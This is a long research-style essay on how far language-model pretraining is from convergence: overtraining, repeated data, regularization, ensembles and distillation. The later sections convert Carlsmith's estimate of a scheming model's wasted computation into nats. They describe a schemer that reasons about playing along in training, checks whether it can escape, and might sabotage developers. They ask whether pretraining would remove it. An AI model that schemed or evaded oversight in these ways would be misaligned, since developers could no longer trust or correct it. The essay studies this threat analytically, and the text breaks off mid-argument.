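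Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models and found no plateau, even at 10,000 tokens per parameter for a model with 150 million parameters and up to 1,000 for models of up to 6 billion. This is evidence against an earlier suggestion that extra tokens stop helping at some point, but the loss could still be converging, since a power law approaching a limit would show no plateau either.

They also refitted Hoffmann's formula four times, each time including longer runs. The curves became flatter, and they concluded that fits to runs with ordinary ratios overestimate the benefit of extra tokens. Their published constants can be used to estimate the gap for a model with Llama 3 8B's dimensions:

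| Runs included in the fit | Converged loss (nats) | Gap at 15 trillion tokens (nats) | Gap as a share of converged loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 tokens per parameter | 1.33 | 0.50 | 38% |
| Up to 250 | 1.71 | 0.31 | 18% |
| Up to 500 | 1.83 | 0.28 | 15% |
| All runs | 2.01 | 0.10 | 5% |

The constants are rounded to two decimals, which makes the gaps in nats uncertain by around 15 percent. Adding long runs to the fit had a much larger effect, cutting the estimated gap to about a fifth of its previous size. An estimate for a heavily overtrained model is therefore unreliable if it comes only from ordinary runs. The main refit of Hoffmann's data is also based on ordinary runs, yet it gives a smaller gap than any of these. Sardana's group had only 47 models, and none of the four curves fitted the longest runs of the 150-million-parameter model well, which suggests that the formula itself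 may be wrong at extreme ratios. For Llama 3 8B, a gap of 2 to 5 percent seems most defensible.

### Overtrained models can be harder to fine-tune

A lower pretraining loss doesn't guarantee a better model after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specialised dataset. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that past some point extra pretraining can make the fine-tuned model worse. They call this catastrophic overtraining.

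"Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune" reports an experiment in which checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, were each fine-tuned on the same instruction-following data. The learning rate was chosen separately for each checkpoint to maximise performance on the new task, and results were averaged over three runs. The base model improved throughout pretraining. But after fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 percent lower than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2 percent lower on ARC, a set of science questions. Its overall performance fell to the level of a model pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

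The effect did not appear in OLMo-7B, which was also trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with roughly 2,500 where the decline began in the smaller model. If the decline depends on this ratio, the OLMo-7B result is weak evidence about Llama 3 8B, which was trained on 1,875 tokens per parameter.

The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones had a lower learning rate as well as more training tokens. To remove this confounder, Springer and colleagues trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on budgets of 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in each run. They then added random noise to the weights or fine-tuned the models. The same disturbance did more damage to models with more pretraining. At first the base model improved faster than its sensitivity grew, so the disturbed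 model still got better. Eventually sensitivity grew faster, and the disturbed model got worse.

They also proved a version of this for a simple linear network that learns the features of its task one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Each new feature reduces the error but also adds a direction in which the noise can do harm. Once the features are weak enough, the harm exceeds the benefit.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute catastrophic overtraining more to the learning rate than to the number of tokens. Their explanation depends on sharpness, or how steeply the loss curves upwards around the current weights. In a valley with loss ½hx², where h is the sharpness and x is the distance from the minimum, each step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate. If h is more than 2/η, each step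 overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than the last. A high learning rate therefore keeps the weights out of sharp valleys, which they can enter when the learning rate is lowered. In a sharper valley, a fine-tuning step of a given size raises the pretraining loss more.

Rofin and colleagues measured sharpness by adding noise to the weights and recording how much the predictions changed. In Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, which were both trained with a long phase of constant learning rate, sharpness was flat during that phase and rose steeply when the rate fell. In SmolLM3, forgetting during fine-tuning jumped at the same point. They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. It also has to be reconciled with the controlled experiment, in which every model finished at a learning rate of zero but those trained on more tokens were still more fragile. One possibility is that longer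 cosine schedules have more steps at low rates, which gives the weights more time to move into sharp valleys of the loss.

Members of the original group then tested whether developers can avoid the problem. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) used an optimizer that favors weights whose loss stays low when they are changed slightly. It computes the gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher and applies that gradient to the original weights, which roughly doubles the computation per step. They trained a 60-million-parameter model on 192 billion tokens and then fine-tuned it on code. At the same fine-tuning loss, pretraining loss rose by about 0.1, compared with 0.5 for a model pretrained with AdamW. The advantage remained when the models had equal pretraining loss, so a low pretraining loss doesn't have to make a model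 fragile in fine-tuning.

The learning-rate schedule had a similar effect. Watts and colleagues found that, for the same model, a final decay lasting 20 percent of the run gave the lowest pretraining loss, but the shortest decay they tried, 5 percent, gave the best results after fine-tuning. The schedule that brings a run closest to its converged loss may therefore not be the best choice.

To save compute on a larger model, the researchers used the new optimizer only at the end of training. They took OLMo-2-1B, which had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it with the new optimizer for another 50 billion, about 1 percent of the total. Compared with the standard recipe, this reduced forgetting by 31 percent after fine-tuning on mathematics and by 40 percent after storing the weights with 4 bits each.

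## Finite data: single passes, repetition and overfitting

Overtraining moves a model towards its converged loss only while there is more text to train on. A developer who runs out can repeat the text, but this helps only until the validation loss reaches its minimum.

During a single pass over a well-shuffled corpus without duplicates, every batch is new to the model. The training loss therefore matches the loss on held-out text from the same sources throughout the run, so the model hasn't overfitted. Duplicates weaken the match, because the model may train on a second copy of a web page after learning from the first. Marin's team found that a validation set with different formatting also weakens it.

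A single pass doesn't teach the model everything it could learn from its training text either. Each document changes the weights in only one small step. The model processes documents from the first hour of training when it has barely learned grammar, and it could learn more from them later. To measure how much more, researchers have to train on the same text again and compare the result with training on fresh text.

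### What a repeated token is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues made this comparison in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), when most language models were trained for a single epoch. They trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion total tokens and for up to 1,500 epochs. They used text from C4, a web corpus, reshuffled it after every epoch, and measured the loss on held-out text.

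One set of experiments fixed the model size and the total number of training tokens, and varied how many of those tokens were unique. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that saw 44 billion tokens four times finished with a validation loss only 0.5 percent higher than one that saw 178 billion tokens once, an observed difference of about 0.01 nats. Extrapolating the main refit of Hoffmann's formula gives a convergence gap of 0.16 nats for a run of this size, so repeating text raised the loss very little by comparison. Scores on 19 language tasks also showed no significant difference up to about four epochs.

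Muennighoff and colleagues then fitted a formula that converts repeated tokens into an equivalent number of fresh ones:

effective tokens = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. When R is small, the formula gives almost U × (1 + R), so a repeated token counts nearly as much as a fresh one. As R grows, each further pass adds less, and the number of effective tokens approaches about 16 times U. The table applies the formula, and its last column assumes that the training term shrinks with effective tokens at the rate in the main refit.

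| Epochs | Equivalent number of fresh passes | Training term left, as a share of its single-pass value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 78% |
| 4 | 3.72 | 62% |
| 8 | 6.6 | 50% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 42% |
| Unlimited | 16 | 36% |

By this calculation, training the smaller Olmo 3 model on its 5.93 trillion tokens a second time would lower its loss by about 0.010 nats, out of an extrapolated gap of 0.044 nats, and would double the training compute.

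A single pass leaves much more to learn when the dataset is tiny. With 100 million tokens, the compute-optimal model has about 7 million parameters. Muennighoff and colleagues cut the loss by more than half by using 20 to 60 times as many parameters and epochs, which took about 7,000 times the compute. According to their fit, slightly more of any extra compute should go to epochs than to parameters. In a test with 25 billion different tokens, they reached a lower loss by using 27 percent fewer parameters than Chinchilla's rule suggests.

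The formula can only describe a loss that falls or levels off. Models trained for 44 epochs had a loss that rose midway through training, and the formula badly underestimated their final loss. The equivalence to 16 fresh passes is therefore an extrapolation from runs whose loss did not rise. Muennighoff and colleagues expected that suitable regularization, meaning any technique that discourages a model from fitting the peculiarities of its training text, could prevent the rise.

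### Why the validation loss turns upward

A model trained repeatedly on the same text learns quirks that don't recur elsewhere, such as a typing error or a stranger's phone number. Remembering these details lowers the loss on the training text only on later passes, once the model has already seen them, and it can make predictions on other text worse.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, worked this out for a simplified model, a linear regression in which each example contains one piece of knowledge and some random noise. Suppose that a piece of knowledge appears m times in the data, and that after some number of passes a fraction u of it remains unlearned. Its contribution to the error on new examples is proportional to

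s × u² + (σ²/m) × (1 − u)²

where s is the strength of the real signal and σ² is the variance of the noise. The first part is knowledge the model still lacks, and the second is noise it has absorbed while learning. With s = 1 and σ²/m = 0.25, numbers chosen only for illustration, the error is 1 before training and 0.31 when half is learned. It reaches its minimum of 0.20 when 80 percent is learned, then climbs to 0.25 if training continues until nothing is left to learn. Less noise, or more appearances in the data, moves the minimum later.

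In real models, validation loss can rise for a long time after reaching its minimum. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a 150-million-parameter model for 100 epochs on 75 million tokens, about a fortieth of the compute-optimal amount. Validation loss reached its minimum of 4.015 nats at epoch 16 and rose for the remaining 84 epochs. A developer who stopped at epoch 16 could say that the model had converged on this dataset.

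The learning-rate schedule affects this minimum. Chen and colleagues measured the loss during the constant phase of a warmup-stable-decay schedule and left out the final decay, so 4.015 is higher than a finished model would have reached. Li and colleagues compared schedules and found that the validation loss started to rise after fewer repetitions when the decay began earlier, and after the most repetitions when the rate stayed constant. They suggest that a model fits repeated examples more closely at a low learning rate because the noise from large steps no longer interferes with memorization.

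### Heavier regularization on the same text

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how low the loss could go on a fixed dataset with unlimited compute. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text, for which a compute-optimal model would have about 10 million parameters.

With the usual settings, training a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens for too many epochs made its loss rise. Increasing the number of parameters tenfold improved the loss by less than 0.1 nats, and the largest model did worse than one with 600 million parameters, even with the learning rate and number of epochs tuned for each size. The best loss under this recipe was 3.75 nats. Someone who had tried only these settings might reasonably have concluded that a lower loss wasn't possible with the same data.

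Kim and colleagues then increased the weight decay, the penalty on large weights. The penalty tends to shrink a weight that serves only a single memorized passage, while gradients from many documents keep a generally useful weight large. Developers commonly set weight decay to 0.1, following GPT-3. The team tuned weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs together until changing any one of them no longer helped. The best weight decay was 0.8 for the smallest model and 3.2, or 32 times the usual value, for the two largest. The best epoch count was 16 for the two smaller models and 8 for the two larger ones.

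With these settings the loss fell with every increase in size and followed

L = 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02

where N is the number of parameters in billions. The formula puts the 1.4-billion-parameter model only about 0.04 nats above the limit of 3.43, so this extrapolation is short compared with those for Chinchilla. The estimated limit also varied by at most 0.02 nats across three random seeds. Regularization had lowered the best loss on the same text by about 0.3 nats.

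Altering the text itself during training has a similar effect. Chen and colleagues replaced 15 percent of the input tokens with random ones but still trained the model to predict the original text. This lowered the minimum from 4.015 to 3.841 and moved it from epoch 16 to epoch 28. Reversing half the sequences lowered it to 3.910 at epoch 32. Training the model to predict a token up to five places ahead, usually the next one, gave 3.870 at epoch 60. The best combination used all three kinds of change and reached 3.805. These changes make a passage harder to memorize because the model rarely gets the same prediction problem twice.

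These gains may depend partly on the baseline being weakly regularized. Chen and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.033, while Kim and colleagues found 0.8 best for a model of the same size on a somewhat larger dataset. A baseline with stronger weight decay might have had a lower minimum, and the benefits of the two kinds of regularization might not add up.

### Ensembles and distillation

Even the regularized limit of 3.43 nats applies only to a single model. An ensemble, which averages the predictions of several models trained separately with different random starting weights and data orders, can go below it. Kim and colleagues found that with K models of 300 million parameters each, the excess loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/K. Three such models beat the extrapolated limit for a single model of any size, and the limit for an unlimited number of them was 3.34 nats.

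One explanation, which the paper takes from earlier theoretical work, is that a text has many features that help prediction, and a single model tends to learn only some of them, while separately trained models pick up different ones. Members of a large ensemble did better with more epochs and less weight decay than were best for a model on its own. These settings made each member more overfitted but lowered the limit for the ensemble to 3.27. Also extrapolating to members of unlimited size gave a limit of 3.17.

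The table sets these results side by side. All the losses are validation losses from 200 million different training tokens.

| Recipe | Loss (nats) | Observed or extrapolated |
|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, best size and number of epochs | 3.75 | Observed |
| One regularized model, 300 million parameters | 3.57 | Observed |
| One regularized model, unlimited size | 3.43 | Extrapolated |
| One 300-million-parameter model, distilled from eight | 3.36 | Observed |
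| Unlimited ensemble, settings tuned for a single model | 3.34 | Extrapolated |
| Ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models | 3.32 | Observed |
| Unlimited ensemble, settings tuned for the ensemble | 3.27 | Extrapolated |
| Unlimited ensemble of models of unlimited size | 3.17 | Extrapolated twice |

With the data held fixed, the loss could therefore fall at least 0.43 nats below the point where the usual recipe stopped improving, and 0.58 nats if the extrapolations are right. All of these losses are far above the converged loss, because 200 million tokens is so little text. Kim and colleagues repeated the work with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and extrapolated their recipes to unlimited text, which gave losses of 1.89 to 1.96. So even the best recipe on 200 million tokens would end more than 1.2 nats above the loss they expect from unlimited text.

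They also expressed the gains as data efficiency, meaning how many times as much text the usual recipe would need to reach the same loss. It would need 5.17 times as much to match the 3.17 limit and 2.29 times as much to match the regularized limit of 3.43. Both figures rely on extrapolated losses. Among the models the team trained, the best ensemble, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, had a data efficiency of 3.75, and the best single model had 2.09.

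An ensemble of eight takes eight times as much compute to run. The team avoided most of this extra compute through distillation, in which a new model learns from the output of an existing one. They had the ensemble generate text, then trained a 300-million-parameter student on a mixture of that text and the original tokens. The student reached 3.36 nats, against 3.57 for the best regularized model of its size, and kept 83 percent of the ensemble's advantage. A student that learned from a single teacher of its own size reached about 3.43, as low as the limit for regularized models. Neither student was trained on new human-written text, so 3.57 was not the best loss a 300-million-parameter model could reach with this data.

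Q Labs, a research company, has since claimed larger gains in data efficiency. According to its *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), an ensemble of ten models with 1.8 billion parameters each, trained on 100 million tokens, matched the performance a standard model would need a billion tokens to reach. Part of the method was to run ten of each model's layers four times in a row during the second half of training.

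In *q0*, a later paper from the company, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) report that a baseline of eight separate models, each trained for 32 epochs, had a validation loss of 3.048 and about tenfold data efficiency. Their new method raises and lowers the learning rate every two epochs and saves a copy of the model at each low point. Each new copy learns partly from the predictions of the one before it. They then use text held out from training to fit each copy's weight in the average. With the same 256 epochs in total, this gave a loss of 3.003, or about 12-fold data efficiency. Training for 960 epochs, almost four times as many, lowered the loss by only another 0.016 nats, to 2.987, or about 12.9-fold.

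Mandal and colleagues got their best result at 256 epochs by averaging 128 saved copies, which would be impractical for a product, though 16 copies did nearly as well. The tenfold and fivefold figures aren't directly comparable, because each group measured against its own baseline and a weaker baseline gives a larger ratio. The Q Labs numbers come from a benchmark the company set up itself. Still, two groups using different text and recipes found that averaging several models lowers the loss well below the level where a single model stops improving.

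### What large developers do with scarce text

Developers of flagship models rarely publish how many times they repeat each source. An early exception was Galactica, a 120-billion-parameter science model from Meta. Muennighoff and colleagues note that it trained for 4.25 epochs and that its validation loss fell throughout. Open projects such as Olmo 3 have mostly kept to one pass. The most detailed evidence from a large developer comes from Li and colleagues at Tsinghua University and ByteDance's AI research group, Seed, who write that developers often repeat only selected high-quality sources within a mixture, while most web text appears once.

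Their experiments imitate this by combining, in each run, web text that the model saw once with one high-quality source (code, mathematics, Wikipedia or medical text) that it saw one to seven times. All runs at a given model size used the same total number of tokens, which grew in proportion to the number of parameters and exceeded 100 tokens per parameter. Mathematics did best with five or six passes, code with four or five, and Wikipedia and medical text with three or four. The best number of passes was higher for sources on which the model reached a lower validation loss (correlation −0.94). This fits the theory, since more predictable text has less noise to memorize.

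Repeating a source was not always a good substitute for having more of it. The effect varied a good deal between kinds of text, so a single number such as "four epochs" does not describe them all. With the share of mathematics in the mixture held constant, four passes through a quarter as much text gave almost the same loss as one pass through all of it. For Wikipedia, two passes raised the loss a little and further passes raised it a lot. In a similar test, repeating mathematics hardly changed the loss on unrelated text (news and scientific papers).

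The best number of passes also rose slightly with model size, which was unexpected given earlier studies. A larger model overfits sooner on the same dataset, so the best number falls towards one, but it rises if the dataset grows with the model, as it usually does in practice. Li and colleagues conclude that a repetition count that is safe for a small model should also be safe for a larger one at the same ratio of tokens to parameters. But their main experiments kept the learning rate constant after the warm-up, and this schedule tolerated the most repetition in their comparison. A production run with a final decay would probably do best with somewhat fewer passes.

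How soon developers will need to repeat most of their text depends on how much text there is. In the Epoch AI analysis *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This estimate includes an allowance for repetition, which raised it two- to fivefold, so the text itself amounts to roughly 60 to 150 trillion tokens. The team expected language models to use the full stock between 2026 and 2032, a period that has now begun, or sooner if developers overtrain heavily. Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens were about 5 percent of the estimated 300 trillion. According to figures that Kim and colleagues cite, the amount of web text grows by only 3 percent a year while compute for pretraining grows fourfold.

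If the scaling laws hold that far, the convergence gap would be small by the time text ran out. At 300 trillion effective tokens, the training term is about 0.011 nats on the main refit and about 0.031 with the unrounded original constants. Both figures are extrapolations far beyond any run in either fit. Most of the remaining room for improvement would be in the size term. Villalobos and colleagues also find room for gains from size in a toy model where data stays at 300 trillion tokens and models keep growing. Those gains level off after the equivalent of about two more orders of magnitude of ordinary scaling.

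### From 200 million tokens to trillions

The experiments with the worst overfitting used more parameters than tokens. Chen and colleagues had two parameters for every unique token, and Mandal and colleagues had 18. By contrast, Llama 3's largest model had 39 tokens for every parameter, and its smallest had 1,875. Models with that much text per parameter have little room to memorize it, so a few extra passes would probably harm them less than they harmed the small models. The 8.7-billion-parameter model tested by Muennighoff and colleagues is closer to practice, with about five unique tokens per parameter. After four epochs, its loss was only half a percent higher than it would have been with fresh text throughout.

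The data-efficiency gains may carry over to larger datasets better than the overfitting does. Kim and colleagues found that their best recipe needed about a fifth as much text as the usual one at every size they tried, from 200 million tokens to 1.6 billion. The curves they fitted for the different recipes had nearly the same exponent, between 0.23 and 0.24, and nearly the same limit, which implies that the ratio stays constant as the dataset grows. But the largest dataset in those fits is about 900 times smaller than Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens.

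They also tried parts of the recipe on Llama 3.2 3B, which Meta had already pretrained on ordinary text, by continuing its training on 4 billion tokens from a 73-billion-token corpus of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2 percent for one model trained on all 73 billion tokens. The advantage came partly from averaging, since a single model trained for several epochs on the smaller set got only 35.8 percent, and partly from tuning. Using a smaller batch size alone had raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5 percent, and the 73-billion-token run used the original, larger batches. Strong weight decay, which had helped a lot with 200 million tokens, didn't help here.

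Even if the fivefold ratio holds at every scale, it lowers the loss by fewer nats on a larger dataset, because the loss is already closer to its limit. Suppose that the usual recipe and the best one share a limit of 1.9 nats and an exponent of 0.235. Their losses differ by 0.58 nats at 200 million tokens, but would differ by only about 0.07 at 1.4 trillion. Under the main refit, the gain is smaller still, and 5.17 times as many tokens would lower Chinchilla's loss by about 0.034 nats. Ensembles would still offer a large developer a gain about half as large as Chinchilla's convergence gap or nearly equal to it, depending on the estimate, but the developer would have to train several models instead of one. With that much extra compute, the developer could instead train a larger model, which the compute-optimal rule recommends for as long as fresh text lasts.

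## What a small waste of computation costs in loss

The convergence gap is measured in nats, while Carlsmith estimates a schemer's handicap as a share of computation. A scaling law can roughly convert that share into nats if wasted computation has the same effect as making the model slightly smaller. On that assumption, the handicap raises Chinchilla's loss by about 0.00003 nats, a tiny fraction of the loss that more training would remove.

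### Ten steps out of ten thousand

Carlsmith imagines a network with 1,000 layers that takes fewer than 10,000 serial steps on each input, where each step needs the result of the one before. He supposes that a schemer needs at least ten of these steps to get from its distant goal to the conclusion that it should do well in training, and that it doesn't start on the training task until it has finished. That reasoning would take at least 0.1 percent of the computation. He credits this kind of argument to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher.

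Carlsmith calls the calculation "very initial and hazy", and some of his caveats would lower the estimate. A model might do this reasoning in parallel with useful work and so lose much less than 0.1 percent. It might also store the conclusion "do well in training" instead of deriving it every time. But the stored conclusion would take up parameters, and training might keep it and discard the goal behind it.

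A schemer would need more computation than the ten steps, which cover only the decision to play along. It also has to check whether it can escape yet, and it may have to repeat that check often, since the answer can change. Carlsmith expects checking to be harder than deciding if developers monitor the model closely and set traps for it. He compares it to judging whether now is a good time to steal in a surveillance state where the police keep trying to trick people into crime. Sabotaging the developers' work would take still more computation, but a schemer can choose not to do it.

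The figure of 10,000 steps is about right for current models. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives upper bounds on the longest chain of elementary operations, such as adding two numbers, that a model can perform between one readable token and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bounds run from 4,490 steps at 1 billion parameters to 11,662 at 27 billion. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives a bound of 21,235 for a later model, Gemma 4 26B A4B.

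The figure of ten steps is harder to defend. If a step is an elementary operation, adding up 4,096 numbers in pairs takes 12 steps, so ten would not finish a single matrix multiplication. Carlsmith's numbers work out to about ten steps per layer, so his estimate amounts to one layer out of 1,000. He mentions that GPT-4 supposedly has about 120 layers, one of which would be 0.8 percent.

A later essay, *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, quotes the 0.1 percent figure unchanged, but argues that such waste probably doesn't matter for models like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. In pretraining, a model predicts each token in a single pass and writes no reasoning, so Carlsmith's one-pass picture fits pretraining better. The true share could be well below or well above 0.1 percent, so the increase in loss has to be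 calculated for a range of values.

### From a share of computation to nats

Training compute is proportional to the number of parameters, so a fraction w of the computation corresponds to a fraction w of the parameters. Suppose that a model gets no predictive benefit from that fraction. Its loss should then be that of a model with a fraction w fewer parameters. In Hoffmann's formula the size term is A/N^α, and shrinking N by a small fraction w raises it by a fraction αw:

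extra loss ≈ w × α × size term

In the main refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, α is 0.3478. Chinchilla's size term is 0.0815 nats, and multiplying it by α gives 0.0283 nats. Wasting 0.1 percent of the computation therefore raises the loss by 0.000028 nats, which lowers the typical probability of the right token by about 0.003 percent in relative terms. The extrapolated convergence gap is 0.0752 nats, about 2,700 times that increase.

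The loss added by the waste can also be expressed in training tokens. Adding a small fraction of extra tokens lowers the loss by that fraction times β times the training term. For Chinchilla, β times the training term is 0.0275, so about 0.1 percent more text, or 1.4 billion tokens, would make up for the waste.

Llama 3 8B has a larger size term, 0.173 nats, because the model is smaller. Wasting the same 0.1 percent of computation raises its loss by 0.00006 nats. Its convergence gap is 0.0316 nats, a little over 500 times that increase. Making up for the waste would take about 0.52 percent more tokens, or another 78 billion on top of 15 trillion.

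The table shows the same calculation for other shares. For the larger ones, it gives the exact change from the formula, which is slightly larger than the approximation.

| Share of computation wasted | Chinchilla: extra loss (nats) | Chinchilla: extra tokens to compensate | Llama 3 8B: extra loss (nats) | Llama 3 8B: extra tokens to compensate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.000003 | 0.01% | 0.000006 | 0.05% |
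| 0.1% | 0.000028 | 0.1% | 0.00006 | 0.5% |
| 0.5% | 0.00014 | 0.5% | 0.0003 | 2.7% |
| 1% | 0.00029 | 1.0% | 0.0006 | 5.4% |
| 5% | 0.0015 | 5.5% | 0.0031 | 33% |

Even wasting 5 percent of the computation, 50 times Carlsmith's figure, would raise Chinchilla's loss by only about a fiftieth of its convergence gap. The same waste would raise Llama 3 8B's loss by about a tenth of its gap, and compensating for it would take a third more text.

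### Why waste matters more in an overtrained model

Chinchilla's percentage of waste and its percentage of extra tokens are nearly equal because the model is close to compute-optimal. At that point α times the size term equals β times the training term, so removing 1 percent of the model raises the loss as much as training on 1 percent more text lowers it. The convergence gap is therefore 1/(wβ) times the loss added by the waste. When the waste w is 0.1 percent, that ratio is about 2,700 for a compute-optimal model of any size.

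Overtraining shrinks the training term but does not change the size term. Each additional token then lowers the loss by less, while the waste raises it by as many nats as before. For Llama 3 8B, α times the size term is 5.2 times as large as β times the training term, so making up for the waste takes about 5.2% more text for every 1% of computation wasted.

In this formula, the extra loss from wasted computation is part of the converged loss. More training shrinks the gap to the converged loss, but it reduces the extra loss only if it removes the waste. Llama 3 8B would need about 27 million times as many tokens before its gap was as small as the extra loss from wasting 0.1 percent of its computation.

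### How far to trust the conversion

The loss added by the wasted computation is more certain than its ratio to the gap from convergence. For Chinchilla, the unrounded original constants and the refit with five more runs both give an increase of 0.000029 nats, almost the same as the main refit, because the size term is similar in all three fits. Their estimates of the gap differ more, ranging from 1,400 to 4,900 times this increase. The formula of Kaplan and colleagues has no entropy floor, so it attributes the whole converged loss to model size and gives a larger increase of 0.00013 nats.

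The size and training terms may not simply add, especially for a model as overtrained as Llama 3 8B. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, trained models with 48 million to 1.7 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann's formula fitted poorly at the extremes of model size and token count. A newer formula, which adds the two terms and raises the sum to a fitted power of about 0.41, predicted the losses of their largest model with about a third as much error as Hoffmann's.

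With their constants for the newer formula, wasting 0.1 percent of the computation raises Llama 3 8B's loss by about 0.00011 nats, and its gap is about 800 times that. This is not far from the earlier result. For Chinchilla, the same waste raises the loss by 0.00004 nats, but the gap grows to 0.26 nats, about 6,600 times as much. That gap is far larger than any fit to Hoffmann's data gives, and it is very speculative because Chinchilla is 40 times larger than any model in those experiments.

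In *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment that comes close to testing the conversion directly, although they ran it for another purpose. They divided each weight matrix into blocks of 32 rows and forced the rows in each block to stay at right angles to one another, which leaves the weights less free to vary. We can calculate how much freedom each model lost by counting the constraints, then use the formula to predict the increase in loss.

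| Parameters | Freedom lost in each weight matrix | Predicted extra loss (nats) | Observed extra loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360 million | 1.5% | 0.0027 | 0.0052 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.8% | 0.0009 | 0.0019 |
| 3.1 billion | 0.6% | 0.0005 | 0.0008 |

The observed costs, averaged over three seeds, are about twice the predicted ones at every size. If the same held for a schemer, Chinchilla's cost would be about 0.00006 nats. But a constraint isn't the same as a useless computation. Hu and colleagues removed the penalty in the smallest model by restoring the lost freedom in one mathematical form, but other equally flexible forms recovered much less, so lost capacity explains only part of the penalty.

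They also found that, for a 360-million-parameter model trained on 16 times the compute-optimal number of tokens, a loss difference of 0.0024 nats corresponded to about 5 percent more training steps. The main refit gives 0.0033 nats for the same 5 percent, which is reasonably close for a fit to different models and text.

### Serial steps and parameters

The conversion also treats all parameters as interchangeable, but Carlsmith's schemer loses depth if the rest of the network has to wait while it reasons, or some of the width of a few layers if it reasons alongside useful work. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss depends mainly on the number of parameters and hardly on how they are arranged. In their example, a network with 6 wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. But 3 percent of a loss of 2 nats is 0.06 nats, about 2,000 times the increase in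 loss considered here, so the experiment can't show whether losing depth is equivalent to losing parameters when the differences are this small.

Recent papers disagree about how strongly loss depends on depth. *The Depth Delusion* (2026) reports a scaling exponent for depth of only 0.12 and argues that transformers should be wider, not deeper. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) finds that loss is inversely proportional to depth, an exponent of 1. It suggests that most layers do similar work and reduce the error by averaging, like the members of an ensemble.

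Neither exponent was fitted to Chinchilla's size term, but substituting each for α gives a rough range. Reducing Chinchilla's depth by 0.1 percent would raise its loss by about 0.00001 nats with the first exponent and 0.00008 with the second. The convergence gap on the main refit is more than 900 times the higher figure.

### Smaller than the difference between two identical runs

Two runs that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and usually the order of the text, end at slightly different losses. Kaplan and colleagues put the variation at about 0.05 nats for a model with 3 million parameters, more than the 0.02 they used as a general figure. They thought this variation was roughly constant across model sizes. A variation of 0.05 nats is about 1,800 times the increase in loss from wasting 0.1 percent of Chinchilla's computation.

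More recent experiments find much less variation:

- Hu and colleagues trained 360-million-parameter models with three seeds per setting. The standard deviation of the final loss was between 0.0004 and 0.0014 nats.
- *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on three separate samples of a billion tokens each. The standard deviation was between 0.0002 and 0.0032 nats, depending on the batch size.
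- *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) repeated runs with the same seed and the same settings, on models that included a 720-million-parameter one. The final losses still differed by up to 0.0029 nats.

Some setups are noisier. Kim and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens repeated many times and found a standard deviation of 0.008 nats. Changing only the starting weights, or only the order of the data, produced nearly as much variation as changing both. Kaplan's figure may be higher partly because it came from a test comparing learning-rate schedules that did not fall all the way to zero.

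Measurements of run-to-run variation are missing at Chinchilla's scale because developers rarely train such a large model twice. Hu and colleagues note that even comparisons of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters often rely on a single run of each. If the loss of a 70-billion-parameter model varied by only 0.0002 nats, the smallest variation among these results, that would still be about seven times the increase in loss from wasting 0.1 percent of the computation.

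The gap is smaller for small models, because their size term is larger. For a model with 360 million parameters, a 0.1 percent waste converts to 0.00018 nats, between an eighth and a half of the standard deviation that Hu and colleagues measured. With a standard deviation of 0.0009 nats, a researcher would need about 200 runs with the waste and 200 without it for the average difference to reach twice its standard error. Training does not compare finished runs, so an effect on loss too small for researchers to measure could still affect the gradient.

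## Whether unfinished pretraining would leave a schemer's extra computation in place

On the main refit, Chinchilla stops training with about 2,700 times as much loss left to remove as a schemer's extra reasoning would add. Pretraining may be unable to remove a schemer, but the ratio doesn't show this, because gradient descent can remove a small fault early in a run and still have a large one left at the end.

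### The argument step by step

The argument combines Carlsmith's estimate of the waste with the convergence gap:

1. A schemer spends computation on reasoning that doesn't help it predict text.
2. This raises its loss very slightly, by about 0.00003 nats for a model like Chinchilla.
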